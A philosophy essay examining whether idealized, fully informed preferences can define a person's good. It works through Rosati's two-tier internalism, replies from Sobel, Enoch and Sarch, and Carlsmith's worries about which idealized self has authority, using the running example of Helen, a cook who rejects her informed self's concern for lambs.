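Suppose Helen, the cook who sees nothing wrong with eating meat, learned what she would value if she knew everything relevant, and said those values weren't hers. Her reply would be a problem for theories that define what is good for a person as what that person would want if fully informed, but only if a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. The philosopher Connie Rosati defended this requirement in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) and "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996).

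### Rosati's requirement

In the 1995 article, Rosati argues that the knowledge an idealized advisor needs may make the advisor care about different things from the actual person. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To fully understand how this affects them, her advisor has to feel some of their discomfort. If the woman has no empathy, the wishes of an empathetic advisor may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't order a chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who loves it.

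Rosati also doubts that a fully informed advisor could exist. A person can try licorice and peach ice cream and choose between them without becoming someone else. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing what sort of person to be, and normally only a particular sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An advisor who appreciated both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. If Rosati is right, Helen has no fully informed self to recognize or disown.

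In the 1996 article, Rosati proposes "two-tier internalism". Internalism is the view that a person's good must connect with that person's own attitudes, though Rosati doesn't equate their good with whatever they currently want. Something can be good for Helen only if, in some set of favorable conditions, she would care about it for her actual self. She would also have to care, in ordinary good conditions, about what she would want in those favorable conditions. Ordinary good conditions mean that she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. So what a fully informed Helen would want for her counts only if Helen would care about it when she is calm and knows the facts that a sensible person could look up.

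Caring what one's informed self thinks differs from recognizing that self's values as one's own. Helen might find a concern for lambs foreign and still care what her informed self thinks, because she respects anyone who has taken the trouble to learn the facts. Or she might see the concern as her own, left over from a sentimental childhood, and not care what anyone thinks of it. The study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggested that people may follow a future self's advice without feeling close to that self. Someone testing Rosati's requirement should therefore ask people whether their informed selves' opinions would matter to them, as well as whether the values seem like theirs.

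### Replies from defenders of idealization

One could reply by rejecting the requirement. Sarch (2010) concludes that five arguments Rosati gives for internalism all fail, but agrees that she has good reasons to think the two-tier version would be its best formulation. If Sarch is right, something could be good for Helen even if she were incapable of caring about it, and her refusal would not be an objection to a theory of her good.

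Most defenders of idealization accept that some connection is necessary and argue that informed wishes provide it. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch challenged them to explain why they idealize. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if Helen's wishes make things good for her, it isn't clear why her actual wishes aren't enough. Enoch suspected that theorists idealize only because relying on actual wishes leads to implausible conclusions.

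Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a wish formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not a wish for the thing itself. For example, a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants a marriage that the two of them could not have. If she gets an accurate idea of what marrying him would be like, her wish will respond to the real marriage, and nobody needs to know beforehand what she ought to want. The philosopher Dorsey also thinks that theories basing a person's good on their attitudes have their own reason to idealize those attitudes, though not in the usual way.

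Sobel also argues that people are typically not alienated from the wishes they would have if they knew more. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it needn't feel estranged from that preference. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat without worrying that the answer will give them a stranger's desires.

The examples support this factual claim mainly for matters of taste, where people already want to enjoy their food and only lack information. Sobel concedes that a theory of this kind becomes more contentious beyond taste. In Molouki and Bartels's first study, unspecified changes in morality disturbed people much more than unspecified changes in preferences, so what holds for ice cream may not hold for Helen's opinion of meat. But nobody told those participants that the changes would come from knowing more, so the study doesn't refute Sobel.

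Other replies bring the advisor closer to the actual person. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so leave out their ideals about who to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those ideals are among a person's motivations. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that the advice of a more rational version of someone is tied to the actual person's psychology. Both points help with Fred, who already hopes to be free of his hatred, but they help less with Helen, who has no ideal of caring about lambs.

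Philosophers commonly assume that internalism, which requires some connection between a person's good and their attitudes, guarantees that people won't be alienated from what is good for them. *The new internalism about prudential value* (2024) argues that existing versions don't guarantee this.

### Which idealized self

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that anyone who gives an idealized self authority has to say which idealized self. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of Carlsmith whose full information takes a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no human has a concept for and that probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Either he sees something precious that the actual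 Joe can't, or he has gone wrong while being idealized. No independent fact can settle which, because on the theory in question the idealized attitudes make things valuable for the actual person.

Full information doesn't seem to determine a single idealized self. People may end up with different values if they learn the same things in a different order, and facts alone may not tell someone how to settle a conflict between two things they care about. People's present attitudes could instead determine how to idealize them, but those attitudes can conflict too, and some people would choose a procedure that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much. Asking which procedure the idealized self would choose doesn't help, since someone brainwashed by a procedure into loving paperclips would probably approve of that procedure. Carlsmith calls this kind of approval "too cheap". In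 a small real example, participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers that an experimenter had planted minutes earlier.

Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are possible advisors, and that people must decide for themselves how far to listen to them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every way of idealizing him produced it. The philosopher Horne considers a democratic solution and one modeled on trusteeship, and likewise concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self has authority.

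On this view, when Helen says "that isn't me", she is partly making a decision, so a psychologist couldn't check her answer against some earlier fact about who she was. This makes it harder to explain how she could be mistaken. Carlsmith suggests that a person would be making a mistake if they devoted themselves to torturing cats when nearly all of their plausible idealized selves rejected it. But a person who is free to reject even a unanimous verdict from their idealized selves could reject this one too, and Carlsmith admits not having worked out how such a choice can be free without being arbitrary.

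Carlsmith also describes a "ghost" self that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch other people's lives closely, but isn't much cleverer than the real Carlsmith. Carlsmith trusts this ghost a great deal, but less as it builds civilizations and becomes harder to understand. Yudkowsky's scale of distance reflects a similar worry. If most people share this worry, they will be least willing to accept their extrapolated values where extrapolation has gone furthest.

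### When present values judge the new ones

One argument against relying on recognition is that it is circular, because people mostly see a new value as their own if they already approve of it. A check on someone's values should be able to count against them on independent grounds. So whether people recognize their extrapolated values can't tell them whether their present values need correcting. Tom, the proud racist, would disown a belief in equality, but that would be no evidence against equality.

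The premise about what people recognize is probably true as a tendency, but the evidence for it comes mostly from judgments about strangers. The story about the boss produced the opposite result.

A rough calculation shows how little recognition would add. Suppose Helen recognizes 65 percent of the values she approves of and 35 percent of those she doesn't, the shares from Lee and Feldman's story about alcoholism. Suppose also that some values really are better for her than others, and that she approves of 70 percent of the better ones and 30 percent of the worse ones. The chance that she recognizes a better value is then

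0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56,

and the chance that she recognizes a worse one is 0.44. If a new value is equally likely to be better or worse, her recognizing it raises the chance that it is better from 50 to 56 percent. Her approving of it raises the chance to 70 percent. Anyone trying to find out which values are better for Helen would learn more by asking her which ones she approves of.

But Rosati could reply that her requirement tests whether values engage a person's present concerns, not whether the values are correct. Tom's rejection of equality shows that believing in it doesn't engage him, at least as he is now, and that is enough for the alienation objection.

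The circularity argument therefore works against anyone who treats recognition as evidence that extrapolated values are right, but not against the alienation objection. Recognition has some use even as a check on present values, because people's values can conflict, as Fred's do. Carlsmith points out that someone can question a method of reflection because it would make them give up something they cherish.

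### When the feeling of "really me" is an error

Strohminger and colleagues ended their review by arguing that the true self is a fiction. If they are right, it seems to follow that Helen is mistaken whenever she feels that a value is or isn't "really me", and that nobody should base a theory of her good on a mistake. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a judgment by explaining how people come to make it. Its premises are that there is no true self and that Helen's judgment depends on there being one.

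The second premise is the weaker one. A man who says his heart isn't in his job may well be right that he doesn't care about it, even though caring doesn't happen in the heart. Helen may similarly use "that isn't me" to say that she doesn't care about lambs and doesn't want to start, which can be true even if there is nothing hidden deep inside her. On Knobe's account, she may instead mean that caring about lambs would betray what she stands for, which is a judgment about her ideals. Rosati's requirement depends only on what Helen would care about on a calm day, and the debunking argument doesn't cast doubt on facts about that.

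The argument also applies to values Helen welcomes. If she is mistaken to disown a value because it isn't part of her true self, she would be just as mistaken to embrace one because it had been there all along. So defenders of idealization can't use the argument to dismiss her objections and then tell her that extrapolation would reveal the real Helen. Carlsmith also thinks that who someone is isn't a fixed fact to be discovered, but takes this as a reason to give the actual person more say over which values to adopt.

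The debunking argument weakens the hopeful reading, on which people will see their extrapolated values as a discovery about themselves. It fails against the alienation objection, which doesn't depend on a true self. But a particular answer from Helen might depend on believing in a true self. She might say that she could well come to care about lambs but would resist it because her essence is fixed. If she stopped believing in a fixed essence, she would lose that reason for resisting.

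### When people reject values in advance

The last argument is that people are bad at predicting how their values will change, so their advance rejection of a value should carry less weight. Helen says at 45 that she could never condemn eating meat, but she may be wrong. The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is weaker than the 2013 studies suggested, but those studies weren't about extrapolation. Nobody has much experience predicting what they would think if they knew everything relevant.

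Helen's statement could be a forecast or a refusal. If it is a forecast, evidence that she forecasts badly is a reason to discount it. If it is a refusal, she may foresee the change accurately and still not want it. The nobleman who asked his wife never to release him from his promise made it because he expected to lose his ideals. Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. They already know what they would think after reading it, so better forecasting wouldn't help them decide whether reading it would be enlightenment or brainwashing.

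Some philosophers would discount even a refusal. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* holds that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt had they never led it. Hawkins (2010), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, distinguishes what is good for a person now from what would be good for them in a possible future. Something can be good for a person now only if it draws some positive response from them now. But they may fail to see that a possible future would be better for them, so it needn't appeal to them in advance.

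These views support discounting Helen's refusal if she is going to change. If she will come to care about animals over the next ten years and be glad of the life she then leads, her distaste at 45 is a poor measure of that life. But the actual person may never hold an idealized advisor's values. If a government or a machine closed the lamb farms on the grounds that a fully informed Helen would want this, the actual Helen would have to live with the result, and she would still miss her grandmother's recipe. If a life is judged by how the person feels while leading it, her unhappiness would count against the decision.

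Extrapolation could also change Helen more than these cases suggest. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) counts a change as radical if several of a person's core values change, or if something deeper changes, such as their personality. Learning everything relevant might well change Helen this much. If she then approved because of her new values, her approval couldn't simply replace her earlier refusal.

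So the argument succeeds only in part. A person's advance rejection of a value change counts for less to the extent that it rests on a mistaken belief about what the change would involve. Helen may refuse because she thinks that caring about lambs would make her cold towards her family. If that is false, someone can tell her so and ask her again. If she still refuses, the fact that people are bad at predicting their future values is no reason to ignore her.

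### What a survey could settle

Researchers can study whether people would care what their informed selves want, and how reliably people judge which values are their own. These studies can't show whether a person's good has to engage that person. For each version of this requirement, the table shows what two hypothetical survey results would mean for the theory that a person's good is whatever their informed self would want for them.

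| Requirement | Nearly everyone cares what their informed self wants | Many people don't care |
|---|---|---|
| A person's good must engage them in ordinary good conditions | The theory fits nearly everyone, but a single exception would refute it as a definition | The theory gives the wrong answer for many people |
| A person's good must engage them only once they are fully informed | The result makes no difference | The result makes no difference |
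| A person's good needn't engage them | The result makes no difference | The result makes no difference |

Asking people whether they accept the requirement itself wouldn't settle the matter either. Most participants seemed to reject the philosophers' view that people's true selves lie in their considered beliefs, but this didn't show the view was false. A survey could show that the requirement is part of how people ordinarily think about what is good for someone. That would matter to a philosopher who wants to describe the ordinary idea, but much less to one who thinks it needs revising.

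People who use extrapolation as a method, and not to define anyone's good, need something other than a survey. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that a definition has to give the right answer in every case, while a method only has to be accurate enough. They treat Yudkowsky's proposal as a method for finding out what people value. In one form of the proposal, a computer simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in the person's life and developing along different paths. These versions then vote and bargain with one another. The co-authors also discuss Sobel's earlier objections, including the possibility that an idealized self, used to a far richer life, would judge the actual person so limited as to be better off dead. Voting among the simulated versions may not prevent this judgment.

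If a method returned that verdict, the actual person's horror would be a good reason to distrust the method, however their good should be defined. Helen's refusal to give up lamb would be a weaker reason, since she would probably refuse whether the method was wrong or had correctly found something she dislikes.
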